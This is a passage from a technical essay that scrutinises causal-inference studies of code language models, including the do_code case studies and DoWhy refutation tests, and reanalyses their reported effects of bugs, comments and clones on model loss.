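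Treating a mediator as a confounder can also go undetected. Sharma and colleagues simulate a treatment that affects an outcome only through a mediator. They give the true effect as 10, although their printed equations imply 10 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 9. Adjusting for the mediator gives a precise estimate of zero. They point out that only outside knowledge or a randomised experiment could reveal the error. Adjusting for the length of a method after its repair could be the same mistake.

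### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Simulating an unobserved common cause is a different kind of test, with no threshold for passing. *Refuting Effect Estimates*, part of the guide from DoWhy's open-source maintainers, PyWhy, classes it as sensitivity analysis. The researcher chooses how strongly an invented variable affects the treatment and the outcome. DoWhy then changes the values of both to match, for instance by flipping some treatment labels, and re-estimates the effect.

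The result depends on how strongly the simulated hidden confounder is assumed to affect the treatment and the outcome. PyWhy's *Simulation-based sensitivity analysis* recommends choosing these strengths from knowledge of the field and trying a range. If the researcher sets none, DoWhy bases them on the measured confounders and assumes that no hidden confounder is stronger than the strongest measured one. This default is least reliable when the researcher has overlooked the most important confounder.

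The estimates in *CauSec* (2026), a causal study of tools that scan code for vulnerabilities, were generally stable under the other refutation tests but less stable under this one. With a simulated binary confounder of strength 0.05 on both treatment and outcome, the overall effect for the tool Semgrep rose from 0.109 to 0.250, and 10 of the 16 estimates for particular types of library changed sign. *CauSec* treats the reversals as sensitivity to that particular strength, not as failed tests. This is reasonable, but it leaves readers to judge whether a confounder of that strength is likely.

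Without a set threshold for how much an estimate may change, researchers can also call an estimate stable after a large change. Palacio and colleagues describe their estimates for Type II clones as stable, although adding the simulated cause roughly halved them.

A more useful question is how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to erase the effect. If a hidden variable is either present or absent and adds a fixed amount to the loss, the bias from leaving it out is:

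bias = (amount it adds to the loss) × (its frequency in buggy methods − its frequency in fixed methods)

For length in the example, this gives 1.0 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6, the whole raw gap. In the version of the example where a bug does add 0.3 to the loss, the analyst adjusts for length and reports 0.3. A critic suggests that novice programmers write more bugs and also write code that is harder to predict. Suppose that, among methods of the same length, novices wrote 60% of the buggy ones and 30% of the fixed ones. To explain the whole estimate, novice authorship would have to add 0.3 / (0.6 − 0.3) = 1.0 to the loss, as much as being long does. If the shares differed by only 10 percentage points, it would have to add 3.0.

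An estimate of zero needs the same scrutiny. If bugs raise the loss by 0.3 but a hidden confounder lowers the loss of buggy methods by the same amount, the two effects cancel and the estimate is zero. Stability under the first three tests cannot rule this out, so a null result is no safer from hidden confounding than a large effect.

DoWhy also offers a version of this analysis based on partial R², according to PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_refuters package*. Partial R² is the share of the variation left after adjustment that the hidden variable would explain. This scale is helpful for large datasets, where tiny effects can be highly significant. For example, if an estimate from 64,722 methods, the size of the program repair dataset, is five standard errors from zero, the correlation between treatment and outcome after adjustment is about 5 / √64,722, or 0.02. A hidden variable removes that correlation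 completely if its own correlations with the treatment and the outcome multiply to 0.02. A correlation of about 0.14 with each is enough, so a confounder that explains only 2% of the remaining variation in each could account for the whole result.

### Negative controls

PyWhy calls the tests whose correct answer is known in advance, such as the placebo test, "negative controls". The term also covers checks with real variables, such as a negative-control outcome, which the treatment cannot affect but the suspected confounders probably do. If the treatment still appears to affect that outcome, something else is producing the difference.

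When a code model predicts from left to right, the lines before a bug provide a natural negative control. A bug on line ten cannot change the probabilities of the tokens on lines one to nine, because the model predicts them using only earlier tokens. Suppose that, after adjustment, the loss from the bug onwards is 0.3 higher in buggy methods than in the corresponding part of fixed methods written by other programmers, and the loss on the lines before the bug is 0.2 higher. Something other than the bug must have caused the 0.2 difference, and if it affects the whole method evenly, the bug accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.3.

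Finding no difference in loss on the lines before the bug would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a confounder might affect only the part of a method where bugs tend to occur. This control does not work for masked models such as CodeBERT, which use tokens on both sides of the one they predict, so a bug can affect their loss on earlier lines. It is also uninformative if the buggy and fixed versions are identical up to the bug, because the losses on those lines must then be equal.

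### Whether the data support the graph

To further support their graphs, Palacio and colleagues report correlations of the confounders with both the treatments and the outcomes, and write that such dependencies provide "sufficient evidence for creating SCMs" (structural causal models). They also note that DoWhy could identify an effect in every graph.

But correlations, like joint probabilities, don't show the direction of causation. The graph is based on the assumption that long methods cause bugs, and the correlation between length and bugs would look the same if bugs made methods longer or if rushed programmers wrote methods that were both long and buggy.

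Palacio and colleagues' correlations also give mixed support for length as a confounder. The number of subwords is strongly related to the loss, but its distribution hardly differs between buggy and fixed code. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.06, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. By the bias formula above, a variable with about the same distribution in both groups produces little confounding, however strongly it affects the loss. The team describes the difference as subtle and keeps length in the graph.

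Checking variables one at a time can also miss confounders. *Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies* (2024) recounts several objections Pearl raised to such tests, including that two variables may confound jointly even if neither does alone. Suppose half of all methods use one naming style and half use another, as do the projects that contain them. Methods whose style doesn't match their project's have often been pasted in from elsewhere, so they contain more bugs and are harder to predict. Neither style correlates with bugs or loss on its own, so a correlation check would discard both variables, even though together they identify the mismatch that confounds the comparison.

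The second argument, that DoWhy found an estimand, concerns only the graph. An estimand is a formula, such as the adjustment formula, that expresses the effect in terms of observable quantities. DoWhy derives it from the graph's arrows, so replacing every number in the dataset with noise would not change it. DoWhy would also find an estimand for the 200 methods whether the analyst drew length as a confounder or as a mediator, although the two answers differ.

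Only the arrows missing from a causal graph can be tested against data. A missing arrow implies that two variables are independent, possibly after conditioning on others, and the analyst can check whether they are. Palacio and colleagues appeal to this idea and write that they accepted all their graphs. But in the basic graph, confounders affect treatment and outcome, and the treatment affects the outcome. If we count the confounders as one node, every pair of variables is connected by an arrow, so the graph implies no independence and no dataset could contradict it. The same is true of the graph we get by reversing the arrow between length and bugs. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and independence tests cannot tell them apart.

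Adding an instrument makes the graph testable. If no arrow connects the instrument with the confounders, and they share no cause, the instrument must be independent of the confounders. In the clone cases, the instrument is the number of subwords and lines of code is a confounder, so such a graph implies that methods with more subwords have no more lines of code on average than others. This is implausible, and a simple correlation could have shown it.

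Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) turned such checks into a formal test in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, and the test is now part of DoWhy. They argue that counting violated independences is not enough, because real data violate some even when the graph is good, and nobody knows how many to expect. They therefore shuffle the variable names on the graph many times and count the violations for each shuffled version. The data falsify the graph if it does not have significantly fewer violations than the shuffled versions.

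Eulig and colleagues first check whether the test could fail at all. They calculate the share of shuffled graphs that are Markov equivalent to the original, and treat the graph as falsifiable only if that share is small, for example at most 5%. For the basic three-node graph, all six orderings of the names are equivalent, so the share is 100%. With an instrument added, there are 24 orderings and only the original implies the same independences, so the share is 1/24, or about 4%, and the graph just qualifies as falsifiable. They found that beating random graphs is "a surprisingly high bar", which both experts and algorithms often fail to clear.

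Palacio and colleagues also hold that researchers can learn about the graph's validity from refutation tests. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) runs DoWhy's tests on a graph learned from driving data and states more cautiously that the tests do not prove the graph correct.

### How stable learned graphs are

Algorithms that learn a graph from data could in principle provide the missing evidence. Sharma and colleagues note that, without experiments or further assumptions, most of these algorithms can only narrow the choice to a set of Markov equivalent graphs. The learned graphs can also be unstable on software data. Hulse and colleagues measured this instability after noticing that the arrow between lines of code and bugs had reversed between two releases of Ant.

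They ran four algorithms on 23 datasets, of which 18 concerned defects, two concerned software configuration and three came from simulations of software projects. PC starts with all variables connected and removes links between those that turn out to be independent. FCI does the same but allows for hidden confounders. GES searches for the graph with the best score, and LiNGAM assumes linear effects and noise that does not follow a bell curve. Hulse and colleagues then changed one thing at a time and computed the Jaccard index of the two sets of arrows, counting a reversed arrow as a different one. The mean results for the defect data were:

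| What differed between the two graphs | PC | FCI | GES | LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which random 90% of the rows they used | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Release of the same project | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Significance threshold | 0.51 | 0.27 | n/a | n/a |
| Project | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

Graphs for the other two tasks were mostly less stable. On the project simulations, changing the threshold reduced the index to 0.12 for PC and 0.06 for FCI. FCI's low score matters in practice because it is the only one of the four methods that can handle hidden confounders.

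Hulse and colleagues slightly overstate the disagreement when they take an index of 0.25 to mean that one algorithm misses three-quarters of the arrows another finds. The index divides the number of shared arrows by the number of arrows in the two graphs combined, counting shared arrows once. If two graphs have 15 arrows each and share 6, the index is 6 / 24 = 0.25, and each graph contains 40% of the other's arrows. If they share 10, the index is 10 / 20 = 0.5.

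The threshold experiment is also severe, since it covered values from 0.001 to 0.999 when the default is 0.01. Even so, the team saw abrupt changes between 0.025 and 0.075, well within the range an analyst might choose. Most of the defect datasets were small, with as few as 111 rows. The largest was less sensitive to the threshold, and the team suspects this was because of its size. Graphs learned from tens of thousands of code snippets may therefore be more stable.

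### Comparing an estimate with a known answer

None of these checks compares the estimate with the true effect. A researcher can do so by simulating the outcome from equations that resemble the real data, so that the true effect is known, and checking whether the estimator recovers it. Sharma and colleagues warn that the same estimators can rank differently in different simulations, and it is hard to make a simulation realistic while keeping its true effect known.

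A randomised experiment is a stronger standard. *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (2026) simulates an observational estimate that omits a confounder, and tests it against both a randomised sample and held-out observational data. The tests against the randomised sample detected the problem. The tests against held-out data rejected the estimate only about as often as they would reject a correct one, because the held-out data had the same confounding. When the model was instead missing a quadratic term, both kinds of test detected the fault. Running both can therefore help distinguish hidden confounding from a badly fitting model.

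People can also write the counterfactuals. The natural language processing benchmark CEBaB (2022) used restaurant reviews that people edited to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. Researchers can run a sentiment model on the original and edited reviews to measure the actual change in its output, then score an explanation method by how close its estimate comes to that change.

The same approach works for code. Suppose researchers run a model on 100 long and 100 short methods, each with and without a bug, and find that the bug adds 0.3 to the loss on average. They then create a deliberately confounded dataset by keeping the buggy version of 80 long methods and 20 short ones, and the fixed version of the rest. With the losses used earlier, the raw gap in this dataset is 0.9. An estimator that adjusts for length should recover 0.3, while one that omits length will give 0.9. The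 placebo, random common cause and random subset tests would all miss this error.

This kind of test uses a selection rule that the researchers wrote themselves. In real projects, they do not know why some methods contain bugs and others do not, so an estimator that succeeds on the constructed dataset can still fail on real code if its list of confounders is incomplete.

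## Comparing code as it is found: bugs, comments and clones

Four of the do_code case studies compare predictions for buggy and fixed methods, for methods with and without comments, and for two kinds of clones. In each study, Palacio and colleagues ran three models that they had trained on Java methods from CodeSearchNet. The first was a basic recurrent network, which takes in tokens one at a time and updates its hidden state after each. The second was a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a recurrent network that learns how much of its old state to keep. Both had a single layer of 1,024 units. The third was a six-layer GPT-2. All three are far smaller than the models programmers use today.

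### Buggy and fixed methods

The program repair dataset contains 64,722 Java methods. For each model, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the losses of the buggy and fixed groups. They then estimated the effect of the repair by matching on propensity scores.

| Buggy or fixed | Recurrent network | GRU | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Estimated effect on loss | −0.0003 | −0.000023 | −0.0002 |
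| Placebo estimate | 0.0001 | 0.000014 | 0.0001 |

Fixed code has the treatment value 1, so the negative effects mean that loss is slightly lower after the repair, as one would expect. The effects are tiny. Loss is a negative logarithm, so lowering it by 0.0002 raises the corresponding probability by only 0.02%. The placebo estimates, which come from random treatment labels, are between a third and two-thirds as large as the real ones.

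Palacio and colleagues conclude that the association between bugs and loss is spurious. They take the distances of 0.73 and 0.67 as evidence of a strong association, and the near-zero effects as evidence that it is not causal. They attribute the difference to confounders, the most influential being the number of subwords.

This argument works only if the association and the effect are on the same scale. In the earlier example of 200 methods, the raw gap for bugs was 0.6 and the adjusted gap was zero, both in units of loss, so it made sense to attribute the difference to length. Here the effect is in units of loss, but the distance is not.

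### What the distance measures

Let P be the distribution of losses in one group, Q the distribution in the other, and M the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

KL(P ‖ M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P(x)/M(x)) over values x drawn from P. With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. Palacio and colleagues define it as the square, but this must be a misprint, because their figures fit a square root. For subword counts in the program repair data, they give a divergence of 0.004 and a distance of 0.06, which is close to the square root of 0.004 (0.063) and far from its square (0.000016).

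The distance has no units and no sign. If every loss doubled, the average treatment effect would double, but the distance would stay the same. It also depends on differences in spread and shape, which can exist even when the means are equal. A distance of 0.67 and an effect of −0.0002 can therefore occur together without any confounding.

The distance between the two groups also depends on which distributions the team compared. Their plots are labelled "Bootstrapped Cross-Entropy". Bootstrapping a dataset means repeatedly drawing a sample of the same size from it, with replacement, and usually computing a statistic, such as the mean, on each new sample. The paper does not state whether the plotted values are means or individual losses, which give very different distances.

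Bootstrapped means vary much less than individual observations. Their spread estimates the standard error of the mean, as the lecture notes *3.4 Bootstrapping and Resampling Methods* explain, and the standard error is σ/√n for n observations with standard deviation σ. Suppose losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the group means differ by 0.03. The distance between the two distributions of individual losses is then about 0.013, however many methods there are. The distance between the bootstrapped means grows with the sample:

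| Methods per group | Standard error of each mean | Gap in standard errors | Distance between individual losses | Distance between bootstrapped means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| 3,600 | 0.017 | 1.8 | 0.013 | 0.65 |
| 32,400 | 0.0056 | 5.4 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With 32,400 methods per group, about half the size of the program repair dataset, a gap of 3% of a standard deviation produces a distance close to its maximum.

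Several published figures suggest that the team bootstrapped means, though this is an inference. An earlier version of the paper compares the losses of the two members of each Type III clone pair and reports a distance of 1 for a twelve-layer GPT-2. If this described individual methods, the two groups' losses would not overlap at all, even though the team calls the assignment of clones to groups arbitrary. A distance of 1 would be unremarkable for the means of thousands of methods.

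The program repair figures support the same conclusion. If the distance of 0.67 described individual losses, someone could tell buggy methods from fixed ones with at least 72% accuracy using only each method's loss. (The divergence is 0.67², or 0.45, and the best possible accuracy is at least (1 + 0.45)/2.) Yet Palacio and colleagues describe the buggy and fixed methods as "equally distributed" in a scatter plot of loss against length for the same model.

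### Whether confounding explains the gap

Suppose first that the distances do describe individual losses. Then the number of subwords cannot explain the difference in loss, because it hardly differs between the groups. Its reported distance of 0.06 corresponds to a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations between two bell curves of equal width. With a correlation of 0.87 between subwords and loss, this would shift the loss by about 0.12 standard deviations, a distance of roughly 0.05, leaving almost all of the 0.67 unexplained. The other code metrics are no more promising, since the team found similarly small differences between the groups for all of them.

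If the distances describe bootstrapped means, there is little association to explain. With the 64,722 methods split evenly, a distance of 0.67 corresponds to a gap of about 1% of a standard deviation in loss, which chance alone could produce. Randomly splitting unrelated methods into two groups and bootstrapping the means would give a distance above 0.38 half the time and above 0.67 nearly one time in five. These proportions do not depend on the sample size, because the typical chance gap and the spread of the bootstrapped means shrink at the same rate as the sample grows. When each buggy method has its own fixed version in the other group, chance gaps are smaller, so the 0.67 might reflect a real shift, though only of about 1% of a standard deviation.

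Neither reading supports the claim that confounding made a null effect look like a strong association. Comparing the raw difference in mean loss with the adjusted difference would test this directly. If the raw difference were 0.1 and the adjusted one −0.0002, the team's explanation would be convincing, provided that the repair did not change the metrics.

The results still support the more modest finding that the average loss was almost the same for buggy and fixed code on these three models. The refutation tests barely change the estimates, except that the simulated hidden cause moves the GRU estimate from −0.000023 to 0.000015, and both values are effectively zero.

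Palacio and colleagues write that this challenges previous work, citing *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*. But both studies could be right, because the earlier one looked at the lines that programmers changed, while do_code scores whole methods. Suppose a bug raises the loss of three tokens by 1.0 each, and those tokens are on a six-token line in a 100-token method. The mean loss rises by 0.5 over the line but only 0.03 over the method. The summed loss over the method would rise by the full 3.0, but sums differ by far more than that between long and short methods, so the effect would still be hard to see.

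The averages by syntax category are more local than the loss because each covers only one kind of token, but the effects of bugs on them are also very small. The largest in either the GRU or GPT-2 is a drop of 0.0005 in the GRU's average probability for block tokens in fixed code. The mismatch between distance and effect is clearest for test keywords in GPT-2, where the distance is 0.997 and the effect is 0.00001.

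That distance comes from the earlier version of the paper. The later version gives it as 0.003, and every other distance in the same table has also been replaced by one minus its earlier value. The later text still uses the original figures. For example, it gives GPT-2 distances of 0.998 for operators and 0.821 for conditionals in the comments case, where the table has 0.002 and 0.179. The later table therefore seems to show similarities labeled as distances, and a reader who relied on it would rank the categories in reverse.

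### Methods with and without comments

To study comments, the team took commented Java methods from the CodeSearchNet test set and made a second version of each with the comments removed. The dataset has 6,664 methods. The Jensen–Shannon distances were lower than for bugs in all three models, at 0.18 for the recurrent network, 0.22 for the GRU and 0.25 for GPT-2. The effects failed the refutation tests.

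| Effect of comments on loss | Recurrent network | GRU | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.0023 | 0.00003 | 0.0026 |
| With a random common cause | 0.0011 | −0.0004 | 0.0015 |
| On a random subset | 0.0012 | −0.0003 | 0.0016 |
| With a simulated hidden cause | 0.0002 | −0.0001 | 0.0007 |
| With a placebo treatment | 0.0006 | −0.00001 | 0.0006 |

The random common cause and the random subset should have changed the estimates little, but each cut them by about half for the recurrent network and GPT-2 and reversed the sign for the GRU. The team acknowledges the failure and says the reason may be too few samples, a wrong causal graph or an inadequate treatment.

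The table suggests a fourth explanation, that the matching itself is unstable and the original estimate depended heavily on which methods happened to form pairs. For every model, the random common cause and random subset estimates agree to within 0.0001, while the original estimate differs from both. Those two tests have little in common except that each runs the matching again.

Matching was also unnecessary. The researchers made the uncommented versions themselves, so they could compare each method with its own uncommented version, and the mean difference in loss would be the effect of deleting the comments. Propensity scores can pair a commented method with a different method that has similar metrics, which adds all the other differences between the two methods to the comparison. If the two versions' losses have a correlation of 0.99, comparing each method with itself reduces the standard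 error to a tenth of what two unrelated groups would give.

Even with a better estimator, the outcome would still be a problem, because the loss of a commented method includes the loss on the comment itself. Suppose a method has 80 code tokens with a mean loss of 1.5. Adding a ten-token comment lowers the code's mean loss to 1.4, but the comment's own tokens have a mean loss of 4.0. The summed loss is 80 × 1.5 = 120 without the comment and 80 × 1.4 + 10 × 4.0 = 152 with it, and the mean over all tokens rises from 1.5 to 1.69. By both measures, the comment appears to do harm, although it helped the model predict the code. Computing the loss on only the code tokens in both versions avoids this problem.

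Comments may also distort the syntax categories. The largest category effect in the comments case was 0.0079, for operators in GPT-2, more than three times the next largest. Palacio and colleagues regard effects of this size as close to null, but on the program repair data, the same model's median score for operators was no higher than 0.01. If its scores were similar here, a change of 0.0079 would be large in relative terms. The effect may come from how tokens were grouped. Java comments begin with `//` or `/*`, and `/` and `*` are also the division and multiplication operators. If the grouping function counted comment markers as operators, deleting the comments would change which tokens the average covered. English words such as "for" and "if" inside comments could affect other categories in the same way.

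### Clones

In the clone cases, the treatment is the edit distance between the two members of a pair, which is continuous, and the outcome is the difference between their losses. For the 666 Type II clones, which differ only in surface features, larger edit distances were associated with larger differences in loss, with correlations of 0.45 for the recurrent network, 0.60 for the GRU and 0.45 for GPT-2. For the 8,097 Type III clones, which differ more, the correlations were −0.06, 0.14 and −0.14.

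The team estimated each effect twice, once by adjusting for code metrics to block the back-door paths and once by using the number of subwords as an instrument.

| Effect of edit distance on the difference in loss | Recurrent network | GRU | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type II, back-door adjustment | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Same, with a simulated hidden cause | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Type II, instrument | 0.0008 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 |
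| Type III, back-door adjustment | −0.10 | 0.11 | −0.27 |
| Same, with a simulated hidden cause | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| Type III, instrument | −0.18 | 0.72 | −0.25 |

Palacio and colleagues conclude that Type II clones affect the loss and that Type III clones affect it inconsistently. They take the Type II result as a sign that the models are sensitive to superficial details such as variable names and white space. That would be undesirable, since a model should perform similarly across programmers' different styles. The paper's introduction describes this as an effect of having clones in the training data, but the case study gave clones to models the team had already trained and did not vary the training data.

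For Type II clones, the back-door estimates are about 330 to 830 times as large as the instrumental ones. Both methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity from the same data, so at least one set of estimates is badly wrong. The paper notes that the instrumental estimates are substantially lower but bases its conclusion on the back-door ones.

The small estimates are suspect because, as noted earlier, the length of a method can affect the difference in loss directly, which rules it out as an instrument. With a single instrument, the estimated effect is:

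effect = cov(instrument, outcome) / cov(instrument, treatment)

Suppose each additional subword in a method is associated with 0.1 more edits between the clones, and each edit raises the difference in loss by 0.5. Each subword then raises the difference by 0.05 through the edits, and the formula correctly gives 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5. If length also affects the difference directly, the formula gives zero when that effect is −0.05 per subword and 1.0 when it is 0.05. An estimate close to zero could therefore mean that the direct effect of length is cancelling a real effect of the edits.

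The Type III results show the same unreliability in the other direction. The text describes the instrumental estimates as tending towards null, but the estimate for the GRU is 0.72, almost seven times the back-door estimate. The team reported that graphs with instruments did poorly in testing, yet the published estimates from those graphs barely change when a hidden cause is simulated, whereas the back-door estimates for Type II fall by half.

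The instrument is bad, but the back-door estimates also have problems, beginning with how the team calculated the outcome. Edit distance is the same whichever clone comes first, but a difference in loss changes sign when the order changes. A pair with losses of 50 and 56 gives either 6 or −6. If the team subtracted in the dataset's arbitrary order, there is no reason to expect the signed difference to rise or fall with edit distance, and a strong relationship would mean that the order was not arbitrary. If they used the absolute difference, a positive relationship is partly built in, because identical methods have zero edit distance and zero difference in loss.

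The size of the effect is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the treatment, because a regression gives the effect of one unit of edit distance. If one unit is a single edit, the GPT-2 estimate of 0.56 implies that 20 edits change the loss by about 11. For a mean loss per token, this is more than the entire loss of a model that guesses uniformly among 10,000 tokens, which is 9.2. A change of 11 is possible if the loss is summed over a method. If the edit distance is instead scaled from 0 to 1, then 0.56 is the effect of going from identical text to completely different text, and Type II clones cover only a small part of that range.

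The team omitted two of the four refutation tests, the placebo and the random subset, for both kinds of clone, citing limited data. But a placebo test only requires shuffling the column of edit distances, so it needs no more rows than the regression. It could have shown whether 666 pairs can produce a slope of 0.6 by chance. The clone results show that edit distance correlates with differences in loss for Type II clones, but they do not establish how much of that correlation is due to the edits.

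### Comments in later models

More recent studies mostly measure whether a model completes a task, and find that comments can have a large effect. The effect depends on what the comments say, and averaging over many comments can hide this.

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, studied the comments that language models write for themselves while generating code. These comments become part of the context for the code that follows. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, neither the frequency of comments nor their broad purpose reliably predicted pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's first program passes the tests.

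An observational result like this could hide a benefit of commenting if the model comments more heavily on harder problems. In a hypothetical set of 100 easy and 100 hard problems, a model comments heavily on 20 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones. Without heavy commenting, it solves 60% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones, and heavy commenting adds 24 percentage points to both rates. The heavily commented programs then pass 0.2 × 84 + 0.8 × 44 = 52% of the time, and the others pass 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52% of the time.

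Pan and colleagues then controlled the comments themselves by placing comment blocks from stronger models at the start of a weaker model's answer. Comments from solutions that passed the tests raised the weaker model's pass@1 by 17.2% on average. Comments describing failed solutions brought no reliable gain, and comments written for a different problem lowered pass@1 by 20.8%. An equal mix of comments from passing solutions and comments for the wrong problem would average −1.8%, which would look like no effect. The "has comments" treatment in do_code can hide opposing effects in the same way, because it groups accurate, outdated and irrelevant comments together.

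Added comments had even more variable effects in *Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026). Three language models wrote comments for existing code, producing 3,300 commented samples, and other models translated the code into a different programming language. Depending on the models and languages, performance changed by between −90% and +435% relative to the same code without comments. Relative changes can look large when the baseline is low (a 435% increase would raise an accuracy of 4% to about 21%), but the negative results show that even comments written for the specific code can seriously reduce translation performance.

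The effect of comments also depends on how the model was trained, so an average treatment effect for comments reflects the particular model as well as the comments. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) measured how often a model's repair exactly matched the programmer's. Adding comments to the test code raised this rate from 5.57% to 7.90% (2.3 percentage points) for a DeepSeek-Coder model trained without comments, and from 5.09% to 12.77% (7.7 points) for the version trained with them.

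*Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025) found that training on commented code helped most models detect bugs that arise where code in different languages interacts, but made some models worse at it. One model improved overall and gained precision, but its recall, the share of real bugs found, fell from 0.824 to 0.775.

Older results, several of which *Inside Out* (2025) reviews, were also mixed. Nikiema and colleagues found that including comments had no statistically significant effect when they asked models to describe or restore obfuscated code. Macke and Doyle found that incorrect comments made models substantially worse at generating unit tests, while missing comments had little effect. Liu and colleagues found that removing comments improved most models' understanding of long stretches of code, though not that of Google's Gemini models.

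Wrong comments also mislead models that can otherwise read the code well. *CodeCrash* (2025) added misleading comments to code-reasoning questions from LiveCodeBench. When the models answered directly, accuracy fell from 67.78% to 39.74% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 64.51% to 45.72% for GPT-4o. When they reasoned step by step, it fell from 92.07% to 70.15% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 94.36% to 87.47% for GPT-4o. An instruction to ignore comments made almost no difference to direct answers, but it raised DeepSeek-V3's step-by-step accuracy to 82.05%, ten points below the original. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact figures are dated.

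These studies measure different things from do_code, so they don't contradict its near-zero estimates. A comment that reveals the right algorithm may determine whether a program works while barely changing the average probability of the brackets and semicolons that make up much of it.

### Why equal loss does not make bugs harmless

The same distinction applies to bugs. Guo and colleagues found earlier that language models often reproduce historical bugs, which may seem to conflict with a near-zero effect of bugs on loss. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 completes a line with the original mistake, passing `null` to the Java method `getPathIterator`. They point out that training data often contain both the buggy line and its repair, because both are part of the project's revision history.

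If a model has learned the buggy and correct versions about equally well, it will assign them similar probabilities. Suppose it gives the buggy token a probability of 0.30 and the correct one 0.29. The losses are 1.20 and 1.24, so a comparison of buggy and fixed code would find almost no difference. But a tool that always picks the most probable token would write the bug every time. The small difference in loss here is a sign of a problem, because it shows that the model has no strong preference for the correct version.

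## Editing the code and running the model again

With found code, researchers have to guess which differences between two groups of methods matter. They can avoid this by making the second version themselves. They take a program, change one property, run the same model on both versions and average the differences:

effect of the edit = (1/n) Σ [Y(edited program) − Y(original program)], summed over n programs

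Every program appears in both its original and edited versions, so features that the edit doesn't change can't confound the comparison, even if nobody has measured them. If the model samples its tokens at random, two runs on the same program can differ, but more runs reduce that noise.

Many of these studies score each answer as right or wrong. If the model gets b of n programs right only before the edit and c right only after it, the edit's effect on accuracy is (c − b)/n. For example, if editing 100 programs makes 12 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, the effect is −8 percentage points, although 16 answers changed.

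### What else an edit changes

The main worry with this method is that an edit can change more than the property being tested. Suppose a researcher renames the variable `total` to `eAJMfVcq` to test whether a model relies on meaningful names. The new name has no meaning, but the model has also probably never seen it, and the tokenizer may split it into four or five tokens where `total` was one. The measured effect combines all three changes.

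*Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a good edit. The edited program must still solve its task (correctness), be valid code of a kind that people write (validity), and differ from the original only in the property in question (specificity). The paper relaxes the last condition because no edit can meet it strictly. Any two properties of a program can be joined with "and" or "or" to make a third, so changing one property always changes others.

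Validity and specificity often conflict. Changes that programmers make in real projects are natural but alter many things at once, while a narrow artificial edit can produce code that nobody would write. A second edit, with the same side effects but without the change of interest, can help separate the effect of that change from the side effects. For example, if replacing names with random strings lowers accuracy by 10 points, and replacing them with unrelated common words of the same token length lowers it by 4, then about 6 of the 10 points come from the strangeness of the strings.

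### Masking syntax or random tokens

The last do_code case study uses this kind of control. Palacio and colleagues hid tokens in their 8,299 Python methods, either all those belonging to one type of syntax-tree node, such as comparison operators, or an equal number chosen at random. They filled the gaps with CodeBERT, which they used as published. The outcome was the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the syntax trees of the original and completed code.

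In a follow-up, *Which Syntactic Capabilities Are Statistically Learned by Masked Language Models for Code?*, Velasco, Palacio and colleagues (2024) named the procedure SyntaxEval and added a smaller model, CodeBERTa. The table gives five of the eleven node types, with similarity measured by the Jaccard index.

| Hidden tokens | Effect, CodeBERT | "Subset" test, CodeBERT | Effect, CodeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
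| Strings | −0.168 | −0.004 | −0.156 |
| Boolean operators | −0.151 | 0.005 | −0.083 |
| `for` statements | −0.101 | 0.034 | −0.269 |
| Identifiers (names) | −0.075 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Comparison operators | −0.027 | −0.007 | −0.186 |

Palacio and colleagues conclude that masking random tokens "has more impact on code predictions" than masking syntax, which most readers would take to mean that random masking does more damage. But they call the two maskings Treatment 1 and Treatment 2 without stating which outcome they subtract from the other, so the signs in the table could mean that either masking does more damage.

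In the follow-up, Velasco and colleagues define the effect as similarity under syntax masking minus similarity under random masking, so a negative effect means that hiding syntax lowers similarity more than hiding random tokens does. For CodeBERT, they report average similarities of 0.76 under syntax masking and 0.84 under random masking. They seem to use "impact" to mean a contribution to good performance, because they explain a negative effect by saying that the model predicts random tokens accurately.

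The column labelled as the subset test is probably a mislabelled placebo test. Dropping a random part of the data should leave an estimate roughly unchanged, so the entry for strings should be near −0.168, not −0.004. Palacio and colleagues report that the values are close to zero as though this were the desired result, which it would be for a placebo test. Velasco and colleagues say they ran a placebo test, and 31 of the 33 effects that the two papers report for CodeBERT agree to within 0.001.

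Two entries in that column cannot be right under either label. One is 5.91, but a difference between two similarities cannot exceed 1. The other is 0.92, for `while` statements under the Sørensen–Dice measure. The effect beside it is 0.011, the only positive effect in the table, whereas the follow-up gives −0.077. The numbers in that row may have been shifted by one column, which would make 0.011 the placebo estimate.

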